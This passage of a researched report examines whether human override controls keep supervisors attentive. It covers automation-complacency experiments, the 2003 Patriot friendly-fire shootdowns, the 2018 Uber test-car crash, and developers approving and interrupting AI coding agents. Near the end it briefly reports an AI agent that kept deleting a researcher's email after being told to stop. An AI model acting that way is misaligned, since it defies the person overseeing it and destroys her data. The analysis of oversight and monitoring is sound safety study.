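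T is trust, and G is how engaged the student was in tracking the ball, on a scale of 0 to 10. At an engagement of 8.2, which matches the average performance with the ball at normal speed, a student with a trust level of 7 would let the robot continue 88% of the time. If her trust fell to 4, she would let it continue 80% of the time. If her trust stayed at 7 but her engagement fell to 6, she would let it continue 75% of the time.

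Trust therefore made only a modest difference, and students who were more absorbed in the ball interrupted less. This fits the general finding that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. But the cause could also run the other way, since a student who had decided to watch the robot closely would have tracked the ball worse. The exact percentages are weak evidence because there were only 11 students.

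### Steady automation and missed failures

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the standard experiment on complacency in 1993. Forty people used a flight simulation in 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored a set of gauges and corrected malfunctions. When the routine failed to detect a malfunction, the participants were supposed to notice and correct it themselves.

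For some people, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either about 56% or about 88%. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. People with the constant routine detected about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while people with the variable routine detected about four fifths. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected the malfunctions very well, and it made no difference whether the routine was constant.

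All of the participants could correct a malfunction by pressing a key, but those with constant automation still missed most of the failures. Being able to intervene was therefore not enough to keep them attentive. The experiment doesn't show that it made them less attentive, however, because there was no comparison group without that ability.

Parasuraman and Riley call this kind of overreliance misuse, and list workload and the automation's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect monitoring. This makes the effect of unused stop buttons hard to study in real workplaces. If nobody has pressed a button for a year, the machine has probably run steadily during that time, and people miss the most failures when automation is steady. An investigator would therefore tend to find inattentive supervisors beside unused buttons even if the buttons had no effect on attention.

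### A veto compared with no role

In a 1995 experiment, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris came close to comparing people who had an override with people who lacked one. Their participants made navigation decisions for a car trip with the help of an expert system, a program that applies an expert's rules to a problem. The experiment had five levels of automation:

| Level | The person's part | The system's part |
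|---|---|---|
| Manual | Decides and acts | None |
| Decision support | Decides and acts | Makes suggestions |
| Consent | Approves | Decides and acts |
| Monitored | May veto | Decides and acts |
| Full automation | None | Decides and acts |

The expert system later failed, and everyone had to make the decisions themselves. Endsley and Kiris measured decision time and situation awareness (knowing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next).

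People who had worked with full automation had more trouble taking over than people who had worked with intermediate levels of automation, and their situation awareness had fallen further. They still perceived the basic facts but understood less of what those facts meant, which suggests that they had kept watching without thinking much about what they saw.

A difference between full automation and the intermediate levels as a group doesn't establish that a veto alone keeps people more alert than having no control. Those levels included the veto, but also consent and decision support, which require people to act every time.

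Endsley and Kiris's explanation gives some reason to doubt it. They attribute the loss of awareness mainly to the change from active to passive processing of information, so a veto would help only if it led people to think through the system's decisions. The navigation task made that fairly easy, because it consisted of separate decisions that a person could consider in turn. A stop button on a chemical plant doesn't come with a series of decisions to consider, so an operator who has one could be just as passive as an operator without one.

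The experiment also measured how well people took over after a failure. This differs from noticing the failure, because a supervisor who fully understands the situation may still be looking away when the fault occurs.

Kaber and Endsley later tested ten levels of automation, and the top two differ roughly in whether the person has an override. At both levels, the computer generates options, chooses one and carries it out. The person shares the monitoring and can step in under the level called supervisory control, whereas the computer does all the monitoring under full automation.

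The task was a kind of video game in which coloured boxes drifted towards the centre of a screen. Thirty students tried to eliminate the boxes before they reached it, or watched the computer do it. Each student did two 10-minute trials in which the automation failed three times, leaving them in manual control for a minute. In two other trials, the researchers froze the game and asked the students questions about it.

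Students recovered more slowly from failures when they had been working at levels of automation that involved queuing up boxes in advance, and better when they had been eliminating boxes themselves, one at a time. Kaber and Endsley think that planning ahead distracted students from the current state of the game, including the computer's failure. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, likewise found that people recover less well when automation has removed them from carrying out the task. If not doing the task makes recovery worse, an override wouldn't help much when it goes unused, because the person is still not doing the task.

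The results for awareness contradict those of the navigation experiment. Students understood the game less well under manual control than under supervisory control, full automation and two other levels at which they didn't have to choose a strategy alone. The most likely reason is that the game was hectic. Removing work gives an overloaded person time to look around, but it may leave someone who wasn't busy with little reason to think. Most supervisors of a quiet plant are closer to the second case.

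Supervisory control and full automation were both in the group of levels with better understanding, and Kaber and Endsley do not report a direct comparison of recovery between the two. Such a comparison would have been weak because the thirty students did only two failure trials each, for a total of 60, or about six for each of the ten levels.

Kaber's doctoral dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, used both levels again, along with three others. Thirty people played a similar game while watching a separate gauge, and Kaber varied the share of time the automation was on. That share strongly affected how well people watched the gauge and how hard they felt they were working, while the level of automation had little effect on either. This is weak evidence that the power to step in doesn't change how much attention people have to spare. But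 the gauge had nothing to do with the automation, so people who watched it well might still have missed an automation failure.

No experiment in this literature seems to give two groups the same supervisory task and a stop control to only one of them. None seems to secretly vary whether an override works and measure how well people watch before they try to use it. Even a good comparison between supervisory control and full automation wouldn't quite isolate the effect of having the control, because people who can step in usually also have a duty to watch, and that duty could explain why they watched more closely, if they did.

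Some specialists doubt that experiments of this sort predict much about real control rooms. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning draw on twenty years of process control studies in realistic simulators to argue that models from human factors research have been of little use for predicting performance in that setting. They also agree with much of Kaber's criticism of the evidence on levels of automation. Their scepticism seems reasonable, because a student clicking on boxes for ten minutes has no colleagues, no training and no real plant at risk. It applies to findings whether or not they favour an override.

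### Consent and exception

Engineers call it management by consent when a system acts only after a person approves. They call it management by exception when the system acts unless a person vetoes the action, as Patriot missile crews could in 2003. Both let a person prevent every mistake, but only consent requires her to respond, so comparing them gives some idea of whether the power to stop a system is enough to keep people involved.

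Heath Ruff, S. Narayanan and Mark Draper made the comparison with simulated drones in 2002. Twelve people each controlled one, two or four drones searching for targets. They worked by manual control, by consent and by exception. A computer's recommended actions were always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for the others. The researchers didn't tell anyone which group they were in.

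People who had to approve each action (consent) did clearly better in some respects than people who could veto actions (exception) or who had manual control. The consent and exception groups could have blocked the same errors, which suggests that having to respond helps more than being able to, and an unused stop control is more like the veto.

Participants' ratings of workload, awareness and trust were less clear, because the effect of the type of control depended on factors such as the number of drones and the accuracy of the recommendations. So a type of control that improved performance didn't always make people feel better informed. The experiment was also small, and only about half of its 12 participants saw any wrong recommendations.

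Requiring approval doesn't guarantee that people will find mistakes. Olson and Sarter, whose survey found that airline pilots preferred automation that needs their consent, used a simulator to test how well such consent works. In their 2001 experiment, 30 Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents, all of which contained a conflict. Either the instructions from air traffic control contained incompatible goals, or the automation was going to carry out the instructions inappropriately.

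The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the automation. They were worst at spotting conflicts in how the automation would carry out an instruction, and most likely to miss them when the automation did more than they expected. A pilot who checks the display for the change she requested may not think to look for others.

The pilots in the simulator had the control that the surveyed pilots wanted, but they often approved actions they would presumably have rejected if they had understood them. Requiring consent ensures that a person responds to each proposal, but she can still be unlikely to notice a bad one if she has too little time or doesn't know what the system is about to do.

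The grocery robot also waited for a person when it asked for help. Mangalindan and Srivastava estimate that these requests tended to raise trust, more on hard trials than on easy ones. They also suggest that students could concentrate on the ball after a request because they knew the robot wouldn't move without them. When the robot worked by itself, students had to divide their attention in case they needed to interrupt. But estimated tracking performance was only about 2 percentage points better after a request in three of the four comparisons, and about 2 points worse in the fourth.

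If this explanation is right, an override burdens supervisors in a way that consent doesn't, because a supervisor who can interrupt at any moment has to keep deciding whether to do so. If she does this carefully, she will have less attention for her other work, and if she neglects it, she will miss the failures.

Having final approval over one task can affect a person's performance on another. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), 12 professional pilots tracked a target and monitored a display by hand while also dealing with weapons. In one condition, the computer found and identified the target and then released the weapon automatically. In another, the pilot released the weapon and the computer did the rest. Pilots tracked better with either kind of help than with none, but their tracking also differed between the two. Measuring only whether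 pilots caught the computer's mistakes would miss this effect.

### Carrying on beside a faulty robot

Most of the missed failures described so far could be due to people not seeing them. Legler and Bullinger (2025), in *How to achieve human-centered automation*, studied a failure that would have been hard to overlook. In a model factory, 48 people worked one at a time beside a heavy industrial robot, which brought them part of a car's front axle. They used hand gestures to raise or lower the part to a comfortable height, then attached eight strips of tape.

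In some rounds, an experimenter secretly moved the robot's arm so that it seemed to malfunction. For about ten seconds the arm jerked in the opposite direction to the person's hand, ending up too high for them to reach all the places where the tape should go. It then responded to gestures again. Everyone had instructions to stop work and go to a marked safety zone as soon as they noticed anything abnormal.

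Half of the participants had a feedback system, in which lights on the robot turned orange during a failure and a display explained what was wrong. For the other half, the lights and display were off. The researchers counted a failure as disregarded if the person started attaching tape within 8.5 seconds, while the arm was still moving.

Participants also called out how good or bad they felt every ten seconds, which lets one see when their mood dropped most sharply.

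| Measure | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Failures disregarded, first work cycle | 47% | 5% |
| Failures disregarded, third work cycle | 42% | 3% |
| Sharpest mood drops that came while setting the height, cycles with a failure | 54% | 59% |
| The same, cycles without a failure | 0% | 8% |

The mood figures are from the rounds without time pressure. With time pressure, the shares in cycles with a failure were lower (27% without feedback and 35% with it), but the two groups were still fairly similar.

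People without feedback disregarded nearly half of the failures, but as a group their mood dropped during failures about as often as that of people with feedback. This suggests that many of them noticed something was wrong and carried on. The people whose mood dropped might not be the ones who carried on, since each group made up about half of the total. But a large robot arm jerking the wrong way at close range is hard to miss, so at least some of those who carried on probably saw it and didn't think it was serious enough to stop.

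They also expected to lose money if they walked to the safety zone, because the researchers had told them that their pay depended on working quickly. In the end, the researchers paid everyone regardless of speed. Herrmann's worry that people avoid costly stops would apply here, and this reluctance would lower P(acted on in time) rather than P(noticed).

Trust fell in the group with feedback, in one condition to 3.72 on a 7-point scale, but stayed high in the group without it, even after failures. The researchers had expected feedback to raise trust by making the robot more predictable. Among people without feedback, those with more trust were also slightly more likely to disregard a failure. Judged by trust ratings alone, the feedback system would have seemed a mistake, although it nearly eliminated the dangerous behaviour.

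Both groups worked in a robot cell with an emergency stop, so the experiment can't show whether the stop made people bolder. It does show that people with the same protection can behave very differently depending on what they know about the robot's state. Without feedback, a participant had to decide whether the jerking was a failure or the result of her own clumsy gesture. Participants who saw the orange light knew that the robot had failed and that the instruction to stop applied.

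The light could do this only because the experimenters had caused the failures themselves and so knew exactly when the robot was failing. A real robot may not detect its own fault. Its lights would then stay green, the colour for normal collaboration, and the person beside it would have to trust her own judgement over the display.

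## Patriot missiles in 2003 and the Uber test car in 2018

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American soldiers operating Patriot air defence systems twice saw incoming enemy missiles on their screens that weren't there. The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian while its operator was looking away from the road. In all three cases, somebody had a control that could have prevented the deaths.

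### What a Patriot crew can stop

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience with such systems, led the Army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the 2003 shootdowns. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, so the operator has an approval prompt. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, so the operator has a veto. In both modes, the operator can also abort the missile in flight.

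The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more cluttered and objects are easier to confuse. Hawley says the automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. The Army originally told units not to use it. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step, and the Army came to rely on the mode after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

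### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. They sent the electronic signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself, got no reply, and fired.

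It isn't clear which mode the battery was in. The Ministry of Defence doesn't specify it, but writes that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that they approved the shot. But Hawley writes that units could "remain" in automatic mode after the accident, which suggests that they had been using it before. The crew could have prevented the launch by withholding approval in one mode or using the veto in the other, and they could have tried to abort the missile in flight. They had no reason to do so, because they believed that their screen showed an incoming missile about to hit them.

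Several failures had to coincide for the display to be so wrong. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered the many types in use worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado met those criteria. The aircraft's encrypted identification system had a fault that the pilots didn't know about. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and lacked the wider picture of what was flying nearby.

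According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the US Central Command investigation attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry also found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence, but it listed those rules among the causes.

It also found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed. This is an extreme form of the trade-off Dekker and Woods describe between gathering evidence and acting in time. Waiting would probably have saved the airmen, but if the target had been a real missile, the delay might have killed the crew. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms.

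### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders apparently wanted an additional check before Patriot fired. Units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, under this arrangement, Patriot shot down an F/A-18 flying back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

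This time the display showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together could produce false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. A second battery's report would normally help confirm the first, but not if the two batteries' radars had created the track by interfering with each other.

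Hawley says that the tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, then ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either didn't know or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

Central Command's summary, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, describes a command centre that had to launch an interceptor quickly and ordered the battery to launch status for that purpose. If the summary is right, the director decided to fire at something he had misidentified, whereas in Hawley's account he never decided to fire.

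According to Hawley, Patriot couldn't fire in standby until somebody acted, which gave commanders something like an approval prompt. The flaw was that the approval was an order with an innocent meaning, so a person could approve a launch without realising it.

The director could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board of inquiry thought there was enough evidence at the time for him to do so, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft, because they had fired at what the system classified as a ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 when it got there. Hawley doesn't say how long the director had to decide, but notes that ballistic missile engagements are often too short to get the Air Force's permission.

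### Trust and training

Hawley's main conclusion about both shootdowns is that the Army had trusted the system naively and hadn't prepared its crews to oversee it. After the 1991 war, the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. The training was mostly rote drills, so crews learned to carry out procedures but not to question what the display showed. In his view, a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever controls the crew has.

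The record of the war suggests that this trust was excessive. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements of supposed ballistic missiles were shootdowns of friendly aircraft. (His label is slightly imprecise, because the screen showed the Tornado as a different kind of missile.) The crew that fired at the Tornado couldn't have known that figure, but the Army had some warning. *Machine Failing* cites evidence that operational testing had already shown Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither fixed the problem nor covered it in operators' training.

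Specialists disagree about whether giving operators more control would have helped. According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets. *Machine Failing* argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the system reliably. Hawley is also pessimistic, because people are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for long periods. He quotes an email from a general who asked how to establish vigilance in a job with "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

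The general's question is a good one, but it doesn't fit the Tornado accident very well. The Patriot crew noticed the track, checked it and acted within a minute. Watching the screen more closely wouldn't have changed what was on it. They needed a reason to doubt the symbol and more information to test that doubt.

The Army changed its training afterwards. Trainees now practise situations like those of 2003 and learn how to query Patriot's classifications. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occur in tests of new software, particularly when operators face unscripted events they haven't trained for.

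### The Uber test car

Unlike the Patriot operators, the operator of the Uber car didn't need to rely on a display. She had a clear view of the hazard through the windscreen, but she wasn't looking.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test operator was supervising a modified Volvo as it drove itself around a fixed loop in Tempe. She could disengage the automated driving system and take over at any moment by steering, braking, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the collision in its accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

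| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | Driving normally | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detects the pedestrian, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Classifies her as "other", plans to steer around her | Looking down |
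| 1.2 | 43.2 | Recognises an emergency, suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | about 43 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | Off | Brakes |

The system detected the pedestrian early but never correctly predicted her path. Its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object that might be standing still.

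The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and the NTSB estimates that it would have stopped short of her if the operator had braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds. The second estimate seems cautious, because at the braking rate that police measured, the car could stop from 44 mph in about 70 feet, a distance it covered in little more than a second at that speed. A later but firm response might therefore have been enough to avoid hitting her.

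The pedestrian was probably visible for longer than the roughly 2 seconds she appears on the car's video before impact. The crash happened at night, but investigators who visited the road at the same hour could see much better than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer driving the car slowly could see a colleague standing in for the pedestrian from 637 feet away. Knowing where to look would have made this easier for the officer, but the distance was well over the roughly 350 feet at which the car first detected the pedestrian.

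### The missing brakes

The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. Uber's engineers set both to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. They worried that the two sets of radars would interfere with each other, and the car's brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing one of two conflicting commands.

Uber's system had weaker emergency braking than the system it replaced. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, it first waited one second, in case the hazard was a false alarm or the operator took over. It didn't alert her when this second began. If the strongest braking it allowed could no longer prevent the collision after that second, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

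Volvo later simulated how its own system would have handled 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results may be optimistic. But when a British testing organisation recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, the standard Volvo also either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

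Earlier in the trip, Uber's system had alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she had taken the wheel 3 seconds later. The alert before the crash came 0.2 seconds before impact. The earlier alert may have led her to believe that she would be warned in time whenever she had to take over, which was false in an emergency. The NTSB doesn't say that she believed this, but it would have been a natural conclusion to draw.

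### How Uber watched its operators

Uber required operators to hold their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, and banned them from using phones. A camera recorded the operator throughout the trip, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually only after somebody reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, fired nine and retrained the other nine.

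The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed videos of this operator before the crash. She had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber might have judged her differently if it had watched the videos, though the NTSB analysed her gaze only for the night of the crash.

On the night of the crash, the Uber car's operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the crash happened about 23 minutes later. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Her phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but it recorded no interaction.

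Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the operator a tablet that made recording easier, and removed the second person so that it could run more cars. A second person would have provided another pair of eyes and would probably have discouraged the operator from watching television.

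### Why the board named complacency

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and listed Uber's failure to address such complacency among the contributing causes.

Part of its reasoning comes from research like the flight simulation experiments described earlier, in which people often missed the failures of steady automation. The rest comes from her experience with the car. She had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, thought those 73 successful trips explained why somebody would watch television in a moving test car. He also accused Uber's managers of complacency for removing the second operator when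 everything was going well.

The diagnosis is reasonable, but the NTSB inferred it from a general pattern rather than testing it in her case. Looking away for 26.5 seconds from an experimental car at up to 45 mph surely counts as complacency. It is harder to say whether the car's good record caused it, because people also use phones while driving ordinary cars. To find out how much the automation contributed, investigators would need to know how often she looked at her phone when she drove manually, or on her first few loops.

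### Sorting the causes

The three accidents look similar in outline, with a fallible machine and a person who could have stopped it, but the causes differ considerably.

| | Tornado | F/A-18 | Uber car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to notice | Crew saw the track but not that it was friendly | Tactical director overlooked that the batteries were in automatic mode, by Hawley's account | Operator looked down for about 5 of the last 6 seconds |
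| Lack of time | About one minute | Probably very short | 2 to 4 seconds for an attentive operator, about 1 second for her |
| Misleading information | A missile symbol and no identification signal | A false missile track, reported by two batteries | No alert until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Missing safeguard | Unloaded codes, poor communications, overly broad criteria | No separate step between "ready" and firing | Volvo's emergency braking switched off, second operator removed |

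Lack of time mattered in different ways in these accidents. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, which would have been plenty for a driver, but they had little information that could have changed their minds. The Uber operator needed only to glance at the road, and she ran short of time mostly because she was looking down.

None of the inquiries found that a control failed to work. In the earlier formula, P(control works) may have been close to 1 each time, and the protection failed at the steps before it. Better manual brakes in the Uber car or a more reliable abort command for Patriot would therefore have made little difference. More reliable aircraft identification would probably have saved the Tornado, and automatic braking would probably have saved the pedestrian, even if the people in charge had behaved the same way.

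### Did the override make anyone less careful?

The operator in the Uber crash had a steering wheel and a brake, and she watched television. Her case does not prove that people stop paying attention when they know they can take over, because nobody supervised the same car without those controls. If she had been unable to intervene, she might have watched just as much television, or more, since she would have had less reason to look up.

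Comparing her with Uber's other operators doesn't show the effect of the controls either. They all had the same controls, so the controls can't explain why some used their phones while others apparently didn't. The number of people in the car did change, but comparing operators who worked alone with those who worked in pairs would measure the effect of having company or a witness, rather than of the controls.

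The case of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado supports the claim even less. The crew noticed the track and responded quickly, and there is no sign that having control over the launch had made them relax.

If Hawley is right about the tactical director's intentions, the director brought the launchers to ready believing that somebody would still have to decide whether to fire. People may well be less careful about an early step when they expect to be able to stop the process later. But he thought a ballistic missile was on its way, which was reason enough to prepare, so he might have given the same order even if he hadn't expected a separate decision to fire. His mistake also came from relying on a control that didn't work the way he thought, and better knowledge of the system would have prevented it.

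Accident reports also give a skewed picture of how well overrides work. If an Uber operator saw a pedestrian and braked in time, or a Patriot crew correctly refused to fire, that wouldn't have led to a federal investigation. So although the three accidents prove that a trained person with a working override can fail to prevent a death, they can't show how often people with an override fail, or whether they fail more often than people without one.

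There is better evidence that the override affected the organisations. Uber relied on the operator as the main protection for the second when the car suppressed its own braking. Doing nothing for that second would have been much harder to justify if nobody had been in the driver's seat. Hawley describes something similar in the military, where officials were confident that they had met a requirement for "positive human control" even if this meant little more than having somebody at the console.

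In both cases, having a person with an override seems to have made it easier to accept a machine with fewer safeguards. This would be a form of the delegation effect, though the people delegating more were engineers and managers rather than operators. The evidence doesn't prove this. Uber gave technical reasons for its choices, including false alarms and radar interference, and it might have made the same choices with some other backup in place. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, left Volvo's emergency braking on, stopped suppressing its own braking, cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. Because Uber made these changes together, no one could tell from its later safety record which change mattered.

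### Blaming the person with the override

Organisations that rely on an operator to justify a risky design find it convenient when the operator takes the blame. The best-known form of this objection is the "moral crumple zone", a term coined by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

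The proposed reprimand for the tactical director fits this description well. He was working with a false track, two reports that seemed to confirm it, and a safeguard that turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. The board faulted him for not using the one control he had left. The Army Research Laboratory's review began as the "Patriot Vigilance Project", to examine how disciplined and alert the operators were. According to *Machine Failing*, the reviewers looked at 20 years of Patriot's development and ended by warning against blaming the operators too much.

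*Machine Failing* puts most of the responsibility on the way the military buys software. Contractors settle the design early, and operators first try it when major changes are already too expensive. This helps explain why known problems remained in Patriot until 2003. However, the study's account of these shootdowns relies heavily on Hawley, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. Design also may not have been the only problem, since Hawley puts as much emphasis on poor training, which the Army could have improved without changing any software.

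The Uber operator fits the idea less well, because she had a great deal of control. She could probably have saved the pedestrian's life by watching the road and braking. She also knew that Uber banned phones. But if people are as bad at monitoring automation as the NTSB says, Uber should have expected some of its operators to stop paying attention, and it had already caught 18 of them using phones. Her conduct could be both inexcusable and a predictable result of the job Uber designed.

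The NTSB doesn't assign legal fault. Its statement of probable cause names the operator first and Uber second, but its findings cover Uber's decisions in detail, and it addressed none of its six recommendations to operators. They went to Uber, the state of Arizona, the federal road safety agency and an association of state vehicle officials.

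## People approving and interrupting AI agents

According to Hawley, the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 approved a launch without realising it. Software developers who supervise AI coding agents could easily make a similar mistake, because they may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day. They can also stop the agent at any moment by pressing a key. Much of the evidence on how they use these controls comes from one company, Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code.

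### How a coding agent asks, and how to stop it

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. To fix a broken login page, for example, it might read the code, change some of it, install a missing component and run the tests. *Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes several settings for how much of this needs the developer's permission. In Manual mode, the agent pauses before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and the developer approves or refuses each one.

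Developers can reduce these approval prompts by writing rules that let certain commands run without one, or by switching to a bypass mode that turns off nearly all of them. They can also use auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks any that look dangerous or go beyond the request. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the developer. In plan mode, the agent writes a plan and normally doesn't change the code until the developer approves it.

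Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automatic check in March, when Claude Code still asked about every file edit and shell command by default. In August, Anthropic started making auto mode the default. Many developers who used to approve each action now get few prompts unless they change the setting.

In every mode, the developer can press the Escape key. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, this stops the current response or command partway through and keeps the work done so far. Pressing it twice lets the developer restore the code to an earlier point. This is much less disruptive than the stops Herrmann worries about, because restarting the agent takes only a new instruction. It also differs from typing "stop" to an agent, which may not work. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions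 an agent that kept deleting a safety researcher's email after she told it to stop.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience, using data from people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approved everything automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
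| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The typical turn took about 45 seconds. Auto mode, which uses a second model to check the agent's actions, didn't exist yet, so people who approved everything automatically didn't have that check.

Anthropic thinks users move from approving an agent's actions to monitoring them as they gain experience. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that experienced users haven't necessarily given up oversight, and it advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action.

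This interpretation is reasonable, because experienced users would probably interrupt less if they had stopped paying attention. But several other explanations for the numbers could also be partly right.

The experienced users may have differed from other users from the start. Someone who signed up in late September and reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five sessions a day. People who dislike letting an agent run by itself probably don't use it that much. Anthropic compared users by how many sessions they had completed, so the rise in automatic approval could come partly from cautious people leaving.

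Experienced users may also attempt harder work, as Anthropic acknowledges. It found that people interrupt more often when the task is complex. Someone who moves from small fixes to rebuilding a whole application may need to correct the agent more often, even if she watches it no more closely.

Counting interruptions per turn could mislead too. If experienced users' turns last twice as long as new users' turns, experienced users who interrupt 9% of turns interrupt slightly less often per minute than new users who interrupt 5%. New users who approve each action can also refuse a bad one without interrupting. Refusals and interruptions together might therefore fall with experience even though interruptions per turn rise.

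Finally, the two trends may come from different people. Some experienced users might approve everything and leave the agent unattended, while others watch the screen and interrupt often. The average rates of approval and interruption would then both rise without any user switching from approving to monitoring.

People's reasons for interrupting agents also suggest that interruptions are a poor measure of vigilance. Anthropic used its own AI model to sort 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, people supplied missing technical context or corrected something, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also interrupted because they had all the help they needed (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). People who interrupt for these reasons are clearly following the work to some extent, but a developer who notices that a test is taking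 too long might still miss a command that deletes her database.

Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have stepped in less because the agent needed less help, but they may also have been watching it less, which the count doesn't measure.

### The same reviewers over time

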